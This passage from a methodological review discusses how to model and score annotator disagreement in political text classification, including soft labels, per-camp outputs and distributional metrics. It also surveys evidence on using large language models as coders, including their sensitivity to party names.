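These gains are large, but they do not settle the dispute. Zhang and Çöltekin used different texts for training and testing, but did not separate the coders. By their counts, nearly all the hate speech coders in the test set and about two thirds of the toxicity coders had also appeared in training. A profile with so many traits may identify individual coders even better than the four traits in the 2025 study did. The table also lacks a model that represents each coder by an identifier alone, which could have shown whether the profiles added anything beyond identifying the coder.

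Other evidence is also mixed. Orlikowski and colleagues' 2025 study cites one experiment in which demographics worked better than identifiers, and another on sexism in which task-related attitudes mattered more than demographics. Neither of the studies led by Orlikowski included political leaning. A fair test for political text would keep some coders out of training and compare a text-only model with models also given the coders' demographics, party, or relevant attitudes, such as trust in the courts.

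### Political images and their audiences

Sirotkina provides evidence on political leaning, though for images rather than text. She trained a classifier on about 82,000 ratings of 1,264 political images by 5,575 US adults. The images covered immigration, guns, abortion, LGBT rights and the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. About 65 people rated a typical image on a seven-point scale.

Sirotkina trained a separate model for each of 112 social divides, such as Democrats against Republicans or young Democrats against old Republicans. Each model receives a numerical description of an image and predicts whether the two groups will give it similar or widely different ratings. She chose this design to keep track of who disagrees with whom.

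In tests on new images, accuracy was 68.7 per cent for party and 78.9 per cent for liberals against conservatives, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. These figures are for whichever of the two outcomes was harder to predict. Accuracy for demographic divides was between 50 and 58 per cent.

The demographic differences were hard to measure, so the weak results for demographics may partly reflect too few raters per group. When Sirotkina split each image's raters in half and calculated the gap between groups in each half, the two gaps correlated at 0.74 for party but only 0.27 for age and 0.20 for gender. A model that also learned from the individual ratings reached 68.9 per cent for age, 62.0 for gender and 61.0 for education.

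Sirotkina then applied the classifier to two earlier studies. Casas and Webb Williams had found in 2019 that tweets about Black Lives Matter protests got more retweets if their images evoked enthusiasm or fear, and fewer if they evoked sadness. In the reanalysis, enthusiasm increased retweets more for images that the classifier predicted Democratic women would prefer, while fear and disgust did so more for images that it predicted Republican men would prefer.

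The other study, by Won, Steinert-Threlkeld and Joo, measured how violent coders found images of protests. Violence scores tended to be higher for images that the classifier predicted Republicans would rate more favourably than Democrats would (a correlation of 0.42). Nobody recorded the coders' politics, so the correlation cannot show whether Democrats and Republicans see different amounts of violence in the same picture, as Sirotkina acknowledges. Images with fire and police may look more violent to everyone and also appeal more to Republicans. Both reanalyses rely on predicted preferences, so the classifier's errors carry over into their results.

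Sirotkina suggests combining separate outputs for groups with training on label distributions. For political text, a team could give each camp its own output and use the loss

L = −Σ_i Σ_g [p_ig log q_ig + (1 − p_ig) log(1 − q_ig)]

where p_ig is the share of camp g that said yes to sentence i, and q_ig is the model's prediction. The targets for sentence A would be 100 per cent for the left and 20 per cent for the right, and for B they would be 60 per cent for both.

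### Stereotypes and careless labels

A model with one output per camp can still misrepresent people if its predictions are rounded to yes or no. Rounding its 20 per cent prediction for right-leaning coders on sentence A to a no would treat all of them as having said no, including the one who said yes. Across many sentences, this would make each camp look more uniform than it is. A team should therefore average the predicted probabilities and convert them to yes or no only if a decision requires it.

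Models trained on individual coders' labels can also learn the coders' bad habits. If a coder clicks "populist" on every sentence to finish quickly, the model will learn to predict "populist" for her every time, and it will get a perfect score when tested against her own labels.

Random slips do different damage. If coders give the wrong answer to a fraction s of texts, a true yes share of p becomes

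p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s

If coders accidentally mislabel 10 per cent of sentences, a sentence that they all consider populist gets 90 per cent yes votes on average, and one that none of them considers populist gets 10 per cent. A model trained on these labels will predict some disagreement even where there is none. More training data will not fix this, because the additional labels will contain accidental errors too.

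### Matching the method to the data

| Data available | Suitable method | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Vote totals for each text, without coder identifiers | Soft labels | Cannot show who disagrees |
| A few coders with hundreds or thousands of labels each, including enough of the rarest label | One output per coder | Describes only these coders |
| Hundreds or thousands of coders with a few dozen labels each | Coder embeddings, or past labels in a language model's prompt | No history to use for new coders |
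| Coder identifiers and many shared texts, but no background information | Clusters of coders who agree | Clusters may reflect habits rather than viewpoints |
| Several coders from each political camp for each text | One output per camp, trained on that camp's label distribution | Hides differences within each camp |
| A large, varied pool of coders with recorded backgrounds | Jury learning | Someone must choose and defend the panel |
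| Several labels per text, and a need only to find contentious texts | A model that predicts disagreement | Cannot explain the disagreement |

Soft labels are a good starting point because they require few resources and often work as well as more complicated methods. A team that adds information about coders should check that its predictions for new texts improve, and that they get worse again when it shuffles that information among the coders. If the team wants to draw conclusions about people outside its pool of coders, it should also exclude some coders from training and test the model on their labels.

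## Scoring a model when coders disagree

A classifier that answers "populist" to sentence A gets full credit against the majority label, although no single answer can match more than six of the ten votes. For a whole test set, the largest share of individual votes that one answer per item can match is

ceiling = (1/N) Σ_i max_k p_ik

where N is the number of items and p_ik is the share of coders who gave item i the label k. For the four invented sentences, the ceiling is (0.6 + 0.6 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.80. A classifier can be 100 per cent accurate against the majority labels and still contradict a fifth of the votes.

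When a codebook determines the correct label, a good classifier should contradict coders who misapply it. The ceiling on agreement with coders matters when the label records people's own judgement, because each vote the classifier contradicts then comes from a person who would reject its answer.

Some researchers remove test items on which coders disagree. Removing sentences A and B raises the highest possible score to 100 per cent, and the same classifier reaches it by matching every remaining vote. But the classifier has not improved, and it will still have to label sentences like A and B in real speeches.

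### Correcting scores for inconsistent coders

In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) objected to dropping items that coders disagree on and proposed estimating how many people would agree with a classifier's answer instead. To exclude coders' slips, they compared the answer with each coder's primary label, which is the label the coder would give most often if she labelled the item many times without remembering her earlier answers.

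Suppose a coder departs from her primary label with probability f. Her answers to the same yes-or-no question on two occasions then differ with probability r = 2f(1 − f), which gives

f = (1 − √(1 − 2r))/2

In a dataset of online comments, coders who saw a comment twice contradicted themselves 29.1 per cent of the time if 55 to 60 per cent of all its labels were "toxic". For these comments f is therefore about 0.18. If p is the observed share of a label, its share among primary labels is

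p* = (p − f)/(1 − 2f)

Correcting for random slips turns a 60–40 split among coders into about 65–35, so the ceiling for such a comment rises by only five points.

Gordon and colleagues then calculated how many labels a classifier would match if it always gave the majority answer.

| Task | Raw labels matched | Estimated primary labels matched |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility of articles | 49.1% | 62.6% |
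| Adult content on web pages | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Objects in photographs | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| Meaning of a word in context | 98.7% | 99.7% |

They also tested a real toxicity model. Its ROC AUC fell from 0.973 against combined labels to 0.726 against primary labels. ROC AUC is the probability that the model rates a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one, so guessing would give 0.5.

The size of the correction is uncertain. The credibility data contained no repeated labels, so Gordon and colleagues estimated f from how well a statistical model could reproduce each coder's answers. On adult content, where they could try both methods, the statistical model gave an average f of 0.226, while repeated labels gave 0.054.

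They describe the always-majority classifier's scores as the highest that any classifier could achieve, which is true of accuracy but not of every score. The real toxicity model found 49.9 per cent of the toxic labels, slightly more than the supposed maximum of 49.4. The always-majority classifier can also be beaten on ROC AUC, which rewards a model for ranking items. On the invented votes, a classifier that gives only the majority answers has an AUC of 0.78, while one that ranks the sentences by their share of yes votes has 0.88.

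*We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (2021) argued that researchers who train models on several labels per item should also test them against several labels. Many researchers now ask a model to predict the distribution of labels and measure how close the prediction is to the coders' actual distribution. Gordon and colleagues cautioned that even a model that predicts the distribution perfectly can lead to decisions that many people reject, because a platform must either remove a comment or leave it up.

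### Four scores for a predicted distribution

For one item, let p_k be the share of coders who chose label k and q_k the share the model predicted. Researchers average the following scores over all items.

- Cross-entropy: −Σ p_k log₂ q_k
- Jensen–Shannon divergence: ½ Σ p_k log₂(p_k/m_k) + ½ Σ q_k log₂(q_k/m_k), where m_k = (p_k + q_k)/2
- Manhattan distance: Σ |p_k − q_k|
- Soft accuracy: Σ min(p_k, q_k)

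Lower scores are better for the first three measures. Researchers often report one minus the divergence, so that 1 is a perfect score, as it is for soft accuracy. The table shows the scores of four predictions for sentence A, whose true distribution is 0.6 yes and 0.4 no.

| Prediction (yes/no) | Cross-entropy | Manhattan distance | Soft accuracy | One minus divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6/0.4 | 0.97 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
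| 0.9/0.1 | 1.42 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| 0.4/0.6 | 1.09 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| 1/0 | infinite | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

For the prediction 0.9/0.1, soft accuracy is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.70. The midpoint m is 0.75/0.25, and the two sums in the divergence are 0.078 and 0.105. Half their total is 0.091, so the score is 1 − 0.091 = 0.91. For the prediction 0.4/0.6, soft accuracy is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.80. The midpoint is 0.5/0.5 and both sums are 0.029, so the score is 0.97.

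Cross-entropy works well for training but is awkward to report. A perfect prediction gets 0.97 on sentence A and 0 on sentence C, so even a perfect model scores worse on a test set with more disputes. Leonardelli and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with Manhattan distance in their 2025 competition, citing research that had found cross-entropy counterintuitive in several ways. Soft accuracy equals one minus half the Manhattan distance, so the two measures give the same information.

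None of the four scores accounts for the order of ratings on a scale. If every coder gives a text 5 out of 5, predicting 4 is as bad as predicting 1. For such data, the competition used Wasserstein distance, which also measures how far the predicted ratings are from the coders' ratings. With only two labels, order doesn't matter, and *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) notes that the two distances are then equivalent.

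### When a high score goes to a wrong prediction

Kurniawan and colleagues proposed soft accuracy for this purpose, borrowing the idea from satellite image analysis, where one patch can be part land and part water. They proved that soft accuracy is never higher than one minus the divergence. In their example, coders split evenly between two labels and the model predicts 0.2/0.8. Soft accuracy is 0.70, but one minus the divergence is above 0.9, which they consider misleading for such a lopsided prediction.

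Moderate errors reduce the divergence score very little, so it stays high. A model that answers 50 per cent to all four invented sentences has learned nothing, yet it gets 0.84 on the divergence score and 0.70 on soft accuracy. A report of either score needs to include a baseline like this one.

Soft accuracy can favour a prediction that makes the wrong label more probable. For sentence A, both scores rate 0.4/0.6 above 0.9/0.1, although six of the ten coders said yes. This ranking suits a team that wants to estimate the share of coders who say yes, because 40 per cent is closer to 60 than 90 per cent is. If the team needs a decision, 0.9/0.1 is more useful because it leads to the answer six coders gave, while 0.4/0.6 leads to the answer four gave. A team that will use a model for both purposes should therefore report ordinary accuracy as well.

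Kurniawan and colleagues also checked which scores agreed with expert opinion. Eighteen lawyers compared the output of models that sorted descriptions of legal problems into areas of law, and the researchers used the lawyers' roughly 1,200 choices to rank 13 training methods. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the lawyers' ranking. Because a problem could belong to several areas, the test used soft F1, a version of soft accuracy for tasks that allow more than one label.

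| Score | Smaller language model | Larger language model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary F1 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Soft F1 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| One minus divergence | 0.67 | 0.54 |

They recommend reporting both soft scores and emphasising soft F1 when readers need a number they can interpret. The evidence for preferring soft F1 is weak. It barely beat ordinary F1 with the smaller model, and none of the correlations for the larger model was statistically significant.

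### Scores for each camp and each coder

Sentences A and B have the same overall distribution, so a score based on that distribution cannot distinguish them, or even detect a model that attributes each camp's labels to the other. The table shows the soft accuracy of three predictions for A, which all left-leaning coders and 20 per cent of right-leaning coders called populist.

| Predicted yes share (left, right) | All coders | Left-leaning | Right-leaning |
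|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 20% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 60%, 60% | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 20%, 100% | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

For sentence B, the middle prediction would be perfect for both camps.

*Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation* (2025) reports how closely predicted disagreement tracks actual disagreement across items. This measures whether a model can identify divisive texts, but it also fails to distinguish A from B, because they are equally divisive.

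Researchers can also score a model separately for each coder. *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (2023) calculates F1 for each coder and averages the results, because a score over all labels mostly reflects the coders who labelled the most. Suppose a model correctly predicts 90 per cent of one coder's 800 labels, but only half of the 20 labels from each of ten others. It is right about 82 per cent of all labels, but its average accuracy across the 11 coders is 54 per cent. The average is fairer to coders who labelled little, but it is also less certain, because an accuracy based on 20 labels has a standard error of about 11 points.

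Small samples also exaggerate gaps between groups. Lum, Zhang and Bower show that many common measures of such gaps are statistically biased. If a model is right 80 per cent of the time for both groups, and a team tests it on 100 labels from each, the two measured accuracies will still differ by about 4.5 percentage points on average.

### Unusual coders and new coders

Models tend to do worst on the coders who disagree most with the others. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets and measured how often other coders disagreed with each coder's labels. When this rate was one standard deviation higher, the model's mean squared error for that coder was 0.025 higher, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible error. The number of labels a coder had given made no significant difference.

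Careless coding may explain part of this pattern, because nobody can predict random clicks and the study relied on the original datasets' creators to screen them out. Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that dataset creators who want accurate models should write guidelines that increase agreement. This is good advice for prescriptive coding, but following it in a study of public opinion would improve the model's score by removing the differences the researchers set out to measure.

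Every coder and text in the study also appeared in the training data, so the models only had to predict missing labels for coders and texts they had already seen. A team that wants to predict how other people would judge new speeches needs to test its model on coders and sentences that are both absent from training. In Orlikowski and colleagues' experiments, coder information improved predictions, but not for people whose labels the model had never seen. If a model needs some of a coder's labels to make predictions, the team can supply a few from each new coder and test it on the rest.

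### Telling ambiguity from a contested judgement

A model can predict every camp's votes and still give no sign of what the dispute is about. Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!*, propose seven requirements for models that deal with subjective material:

1. recognise that an item allows more than one judgement
2. recognise what kind of item it is
3. recognise the reason for the different judgements
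4. predict the judgements accurately
5. match how common each judgement is
6. represent minority views
7. present the result without overwhelming the user

The second requirement depends on distinguishing ambiguous items from polyphonic ones, which people can judge differently even when the meaning is clear. "I hate boomers" is polyphonic, because people disagree about whether an age group can be a target of hate speech. In the invented example, B is ambiguous, so a good answer would set out the two possible meanings of "us". A is probably polyphonic, and a good answer about it would explain why some people reject the label.

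Khurana and colleagues reviewed 64 papers and found that the papers concentrated on the fourth requirement. None explicitly tested whether a model could identify the kind of subjectivity, one tested whether it could find the reason, and none examined how to present the result to users. The counts are approximate because a single author classified each paper. Khurana and colleagues did not test their proposal in an experiment, so it is unknown whether models that meet the first three requirements make better predictions. The last two requirements can conflict, because a list of every view may be too long to be useful.

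### Separate scores for agreed and disputed questions

Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, used different scores for different levels of agreement. Coders answered five questions about each of 300 TikTok posts on the 2024 state election in Saxony, Germany, all of which the platform had removed. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was above 0.667 on two questions, whether the post was political (0.81) and whether it concerned Saxony (0.74). For these two, Ruiz and colleagues compared the models with the majority label. The largest models in two older families, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 VL, both reached an F1 of 0.95 on whether a post was political. On whether it concerned Saxony, Gemma reached 0.74 and Qwen 0.84.

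For the other three questions, they used the divergence and the Brier score. The Brier score here is the average squared difference between the share of coders who said yes and the share of a model's five runs that produced a yes. Lower scores are better.

| Question | Alpha | Gemma 3 (small, medium, large) | Qwen 2.5 VL (small, medium, large) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the post intolerant? | 0.48 | 0.37, 0.17, 0.31 | 0.23, 0.12, 0.20 |
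| Is it meant mainly to entertain? | 0.55 | 0.38, 0.29, 0.37 | 0.29, 0.28, 0.26 |
| Does it encourage reflection? | 0.38 | 0.27, 0.26, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.23 |

In both families, the medium-sized models did best on intolerance. Ruiz and colleagues conclude that larger models are not necessarily better at matching divided opinion. They suggest, but did not test, that training models to follow instructions may make them overconfident.

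A simple baseline makes the results look worse. A model that answered 50 per cent to every post could never be more than half a point from the true share, so its Brier score could not exceed 0.25. All six models did worse than that on entertainment, and only the largest Qwen model was clearly below 0.25 on reflection. (Some researchers add up the squared gaps for yes and no, as *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) does. That doubles the score for yes-or-no questions, and the baseline's limit with it.)

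The study cannot show how much worse the models are on disputed material, because F1 and the Brier score measure different things. It also sorted whole questions, rather than individual posts, as agreed or disputed, even though some posts probably divided coders over whether they were political and others were plainly intolerant. A team can get a clearer comparison by applying the same scores to agreed and disputed items within one question.

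### Uncertainty from sentences and from coders

Two models' scores may differ only because of which sentences and coders the team happened to use. To check, the team can draw sentences at random from its test set, allowing repeats, and do the same with its coders. It then rescores both models using the labels those coders gave those sentences, and records the difference between the scores. After the team repeats this a thousand times or more, the range covering the middle 95 per cent of the differences is an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval.

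Each drawn coder should keep her labels for all the drawn sentences, because a strict coder is strict throughout. Pandita and colleagues measured the effect of ignoring this in simulations based on a dataset in which 123 people judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. They compared two artificial models, one slightly worse than the other, using 5,000 labels. The p-value for the difference in accuracy was 0.019 when they drew new coders for each conversation and 0.045 when they kept the same coders throughout. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the models were equally good.)

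In an invented example, model 1 matches two percentage points more votes than model 2 on 1,000 sentences with ten coders. The standard deviation of its lead is 30 points between sentences and 5 points between coders. If the team counts only the variation between sentences, the standard error is 30/√1,000 = 0.95 points, so the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.1 to 3.9 and model 1 appears to be better. The variation between coders adds a standard error of 5/√10 = 1.6 points. The combined standard error is √(0.95² + 1.6²) = 1.8 points, and the interval widens to −1.6 to 5.6, which includes zero. Adding coders would narrow this interval much more than adding sentences. If the team wants to make a claim only about these ten coders, it can leave out the coders' standard error.

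A small panel also limits the score that a perfect model can reach. If 60 per cent of the public would say yes to a sentence and a model predicts exactly that, its soft accuracy will average 0.77 against the votes of three random coders, 0.88 against ten and 0.91 against twenty. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) estimates a similar limit for ratings of how safe streets look in photographs. A model's correlation with the average rating could be at most 0.37 when each image had one rating, 0.78 when it had ten and 0.87 when it had twenty.

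### Comparing the model with a person

Since perfect scores are out of reach, researchers often ask whether a model does as well as a human coder. Lovchinsky, Daks and colleagues (2020), in *Discrepancy Ratio*, proposed such a comparison for tasks on which even experts disagree. *Learn2Agree* (2021) adapts it by dividing the model's average agreement with the coders by the coders' average agreement with each other. A result above 1 means the model does better than the average coder. Before dividing, it passes each kappa through a curve that turns 0 into 0.5 and 1 into 0.73, which narrows the range of results. If the coders' own kappa is 0.4, a model that agrees with them only at chance level still gets 0.84.

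A model can also beat the average coder fairly easily. In the invented example, pairs of coders agree 73 per cent of the time, while a classifier that always gives the majority answer matches 80 per cent of the votes. The classifier scores higher because it always sides with the larger group, while a coder sometimes holds the minority view. Kucharski, in *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, compared each coder in a real dataset of emotion labels with the consensus of the other coders. A language model trained on the consensus had an F1 of only 0.46, yet it predicted the consensus better than 87 per cent of the coders did.

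A model's predicted distribution of labels is better compared with a second group of people than with one person. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) split its human coders into two groups in ten different ways. After conversion to soft accuracy, agreement between the two groups was 0.55, compared with 0.51 between a combination of language models and the humans, and 0.25 for random answers. The models were therefore only 0.04 below the human groups. But smaller groups give noisier distributions, so the model and the human group should be scored against the same coders.

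### A results table for a political classifier

Suppose a team tests two populism classifiers on 500 new sentences, all labelled by 20 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning coders who took no part in training. One classifier learned from majority labels, and the other has a separate output for each political group. The baseline predicts, for every sentence, that 32 per cent of coders will answer yes. To measure soft accuracy, the team repeatedly splits the coders into two politically balanced halves, then scores both the models and the first half against the second half. The results are invented.

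| Score | Baseline | Majority-label model | Camp model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels matched, sentences with at least 80% agreement | 82% | 97% | 96% | 100% possible |
| Majority labels matched, other sentences | 49% | 74% | 73% | 100% possible |
| Individual votes matched with one answer for everyone | 68% | 80% | 79% | 84% possible |
| Soft accuracy, all coders | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.91 for half the panel |
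| Soft accuracy, left-leaning coders | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.88 for half the camp |
| Soft accuracy, right-leaning coders | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.87 for half the camp |

The models barely differ in the first two rows. Both give the majority label nearly every time when coders agree, but miss it on about a quarter of the disputed sentences. The 80 per cent in the third row should be compared with the ceiling of 84 per cent and with the 68 per cent that a classifier would score by labelling no sentence populist.

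The models' scores diverge in the last three rows. The majority-label model predicts left-leaning coders about as well as the camp model does, but for right-leaning coders it is barely better than the baseline. Suppose we resample both sentences and coders and find that the camp model leads by 0.10 for right-leaning coders (interval 0.05 to 0.15) and by 0.01 for left-leaning coders (interval −0.03 to 0.05). The lead for right-leaning coders is then unlikely to be due to sampling chance, but the lead for left-leaning coders could be.

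A team that wants to know how each camp interprets a party's speeches should choose the camp model. The table is less useful to a team that wants to apply its own definition of populism. That team needs test labels from trained coders who followed the codebook, because a model that matches these 40 people's opinions may still misapply the definition.

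## Using language models as coders

A large language model can label text without any training examples. A researcher puts the codebook and a sentence into the prompt, and the model returns a label in seconds. It might replace human coders, help check their work, or imitate people with different views. A model that replaces coders has to apply the codebook about as well as they do, and one that represents a divided public also has to reproduce the public's disagreements.

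### Thirteen models and fourteen studies

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean took one yes-or-no concept, such as negative campaigning, gun control or moral rhetoric, from each of 14 political science studies. Few of the original codebooks were public, so they wrote new ones from the published articles. The three researchers, who are doctoral students in political science, and 13 models released between May 2024 and April 2026 then labelled 100 texts drawn at random from each study's material. The researchers worked alone, without practice or discussion, so that they had the same instructions as the models.

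The three coders' agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric in parliament. The table separates the seven studies with higher agreement from the seven with lower agreement.

| Measure | Higher-agreement studies | Lower-agreement studies |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha among the three coders | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Alpha between models and coders, without the oldest model | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
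| Models matching a coder when the other two coders agreed | 89% | 81% |
| Models matching a coder when the other two coders disagreed | 66% | 65% |
| Disagreement among models when all three coders agreed | 0.075 | 0.085 |
| Disagreement among models when the coders split | 0.250 | 0.239 |

Apart from the oldest model, Mistral 7B, the models agreed with the coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other. The models and the coders also had trouble with the same texts. When two of three coders disagree on a yes-or-no question, the third has the deciding vote, so the fourth row shows that the models sided with the majority on about two thirds of the split texts. Guessing would match the majority on half of them.

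The last two rows use 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that said yes. This is 0 if all the models agree and 0.5 if they split evenly. On texts the coders disagreed on, two or three of the 13 models disagreed with the majority on average, compared with at most one on the other texts.

The coding rules did not cover some of the difficult texts. In one study, coders had to decide whether a speaker at the United Nations treated climate change as a security threat. A delegate from the Maldives said that it threatened his people's survival, but mentioned no conflict or security body. In another study, coders had to decide whether a minister who thanked a colleague for her campaigning was using emotive rhetoric or only being polite.

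Nakamura and colleagues asked five specialists to label 20 texts each from two of the studies. Even with their expertise, the specialists agreed with each other only 60 per cent of the time on the texts that divided the models most, compared with 93 per cent on those that divided them least.

The models agreed with the three coders more than crowd workers did. Each of 165 American crowd workers labelled 20 texts from one study, half of them chosen because the models disagreed on them. The crowd workers' alpha with the coders averaged 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the models on the same texts, and the models agreed more closely with the coders in 11 of the 14 studies. A team that would otherwise pay untrained crowd workers to apply a codebook therefore has good reason to consider a model.

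### What a clearer codebook changes

In one of the studies, coders read advice given to US presidents during Cold War crises and decided whether each text was about the adversary's domestic politics. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the study's codebook with clearer definitions, rules about what to include and exclude, and guidance on mixed cases. Alpha among the three coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Several models reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with the coders, but two of the smallest did worse with the longer instructions.

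The three coders belonged to the team that wrote the new rules, and they had already labelled the texts once, so part of the gain may come from knowledge that the written rules don't contain. The crowd workers offer a fairer test because they were randomly assigned a codebook. With the new rules, alpha among them rose from 0.05 to 0.36, but their agreement with the three coders rose only from 60 to 66 per cent, which was not statistically significant. The new rules clearly helped newcomers agree with each other, but there is less evidence that the rules helped them interpret the texts as the researchers did.

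A model may also keep applying a meaning it learned in training, even when the prompt defines the term differently. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels*, tested nine models on five datasets that defined toxic, hateful or offensive language differently. The models labelled fewer texts as toxic when given a narrower definition, but better prompts corrected only 34.8 per cent of their initial errors. An error here was a label that differed from the dataset's own, which may itself be open to dispute. The models were about as confident when given another dataset's definition as when given the right one, so high confidence does not show that a model is applying the intended definition.

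### Using disagreement between models to find hard texts

Nakamura and colleagues propose a workflow that uses models to direct human effort:

1. Write a codebook, label a small random sample by hand, and revise the rules that cause trouble.
2. Test several models on texts that several people have labelled, and drop any model that agrees with the people much less than they agree with each other.
3. Run the remaining models on further samples and read the texts on which they disagree.
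4. Revise the codebook and repeat until clearer rules no longer settle the disputes.
5. Label the whole collection, publish the codebook and agreement figures, and allow for the remaining ambiguity in the analysis.

Step 3 saves time because a random sample consists mostly of easy texts. In the 14 studies, all three coders agreed on 1,005 of the 1,400 texts.

If a codebook has many labels, experts may not have time to review all of them. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes a way to choose. Each text gets a disagreement score from 0, if all the models give it the same label, to 1, if they all give different ones. A label's score is the average over the texts to which at least one model assigned it, weighted by the number of models that did so:

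D(c) = Σ_u v(c,u) D(u) / Σ_u v(c,u)

Here D(u) is the score of text u, and v(c,u) is the number of models that gave it label c. Experts can start with the labels that score highest, though a high score does not mean the models applied the label wrongly.

### Why similar coders are a weak test

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that there is little empirical reason to prefer attentive human coders for the quality of their labels. Their evidence supports this for coders who receive a codebook but no training. They acknowledge that a trained team would probably agree more than their three coders did, and a model that matches untrained coders may fall short of a trained team.

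Three doctoral students in the same field also cannot show how people in different political camps would label the texts. The crowd workers could have helped with this, but the survey covered education, news habits and political knowledge, not party or ideology.

People and models can agree on a label because the text is clear, but also because they share an assumption. In the invented example, suppose that three left-leaning coders and 13 models all call sentence A populist. The workflow would treat A as an easy text, although four of the five right-leaning coders rejected the label. If the models split over sentence B, which is unclear and needs more context, the workflow would send B to a human reader. It would miss that A needs coders from another political camp.

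In prescriptive coding, coders' opinions about judges should not matter if the codebook defines populism well. A team can only learn whether its codebook keeps those opinions out by giving it to coders from both camps. Most of the 14 concepts, such as taxes and fiscal policy, leave less room for political judgement than populism or hate speech does.

A model's agreement score also cannot show whether its errors fall mostly on one party's sentences, which would distort a comparison between parties.

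### Party names and partisan topics

Models have made errors of this kind when told which party was speaking. *LLMs as annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2025) repeated the Austrian party-name experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Each model labelled all 200 immigration statements five times, once with no party name and once with each of the four party names, always in a new session.

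Party names shifted the models' labels in the same directions as the human coders', but more strongly. In Vallejo Vera and Driggers' 2024 version, which analysed both groups in the same way, the Greens' name made the models 46 percentage points more likely to label a statement positive, compared with 22 points for people. The estimate for the models was only 14 points in an analysis that did not adjust for differences between statements. The names of the two centrist parties also shifted the models' labels, but had no measurable effect on people's.

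Telling the models to ignore the party did not remove the effect. But on 200 statements about less divisive subjects, the choice of party made no systematic difference. Vallejo Vera and Driggers infer that models rely on a party's name when they have learned what to expect from that party on the issue.

These models are now old, and the effect may be smaller or larger in current ones. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, tested newer models with a different cue. They told 505 people, and GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, that news comments came from a human, an AI or a combination of the two. On a five-point scale of logical accuracy, people gave comments with faulty reasoning 3.35 if they believed a human had written them and 2.53 if they believed an AI had. The models' ratings did not differ significantly between any two of the stated sources. But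 the researchers chose neutral topics, on which party names had made no systematic difference to the older models either. The result therefore does not show that newer models ignore party names on immigration.

A model can also give too much weight to a cue in the text itself. Chatterjee (2026), in *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, studied 9,830 news articles that experts at AllSides, which rates media bias, had labelled left, centre or right. Llama 3.3 scored how positively each article treated its topics. Chatterjee estimated how many categories to the right an article's label moved when sentiment towards a topic rose by one standard deviation.

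| Source of the ideology labels | Shift for positive sentiment towards Donald Trump | F1 against the experts' labels |
|---|---|---|
| AllSides experts | 0.043 | – |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.106 | 54.6 |
| GPT-4o mini, trained further on expert labels | 0.045 | 72.5 |

On six partisan topics, including Trump, healthcare and the Democratic Party, the experts' and the models' labels all gave the same direction for the effect of an article's tone on its perceived ideology. The effect was roughly two to three times as large with labels from the models without further training as with the experts' labels. A researcher using those models' labels would find the right direction but exaggerate the size of the effect.

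The word "cause" in the title is stronger than the evidence. Nobody varied the articles' tone experimentally, and the analysis did not account for each article's outlet. Llama also produced the sentiment scores and one set of ideology labels, which could strengthen the link between the two. This overlap cannot explain the whole pattern, because GPT-4o mini without further training also exaggerated the effects.

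*Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) finds that social-desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that seem socially acceptable, materially distorts estimates of how common a category is.

### Repeated runs, different models and different people

A model can give different answers to the same prompt because it generates text partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random it is. You can get a share of yes answers by asking one model ten times, ten models once each or ten people once each, but the share means something different in each case.

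| Source of ten answers | Why the answers may differ | Invented result for sentence A |
|---|---|---|
| One model, run ten times | Randomness in generating the answer | 10 yes |
| Ten models, run once each | Different training and ability | 8 yes |
| Ten people | Different readings and views, or slips | 6 yes |

Running the same model a thousand times would measure very precisely how often it says yes, but would not bring that estimate any closer to the human coders' result, in which six people said yes.

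In the party-name experiment, with the temperature at zero, alpha between repeated runs was close to 1 for the Llama models and 0.78 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Alpha between different models averaged only about 0.61. Each model's alpha with the human coders was between 0.43 and 0.56, so even the Llama models, which were almost perfectly consistent across runs, differed a good deal from the human coders.

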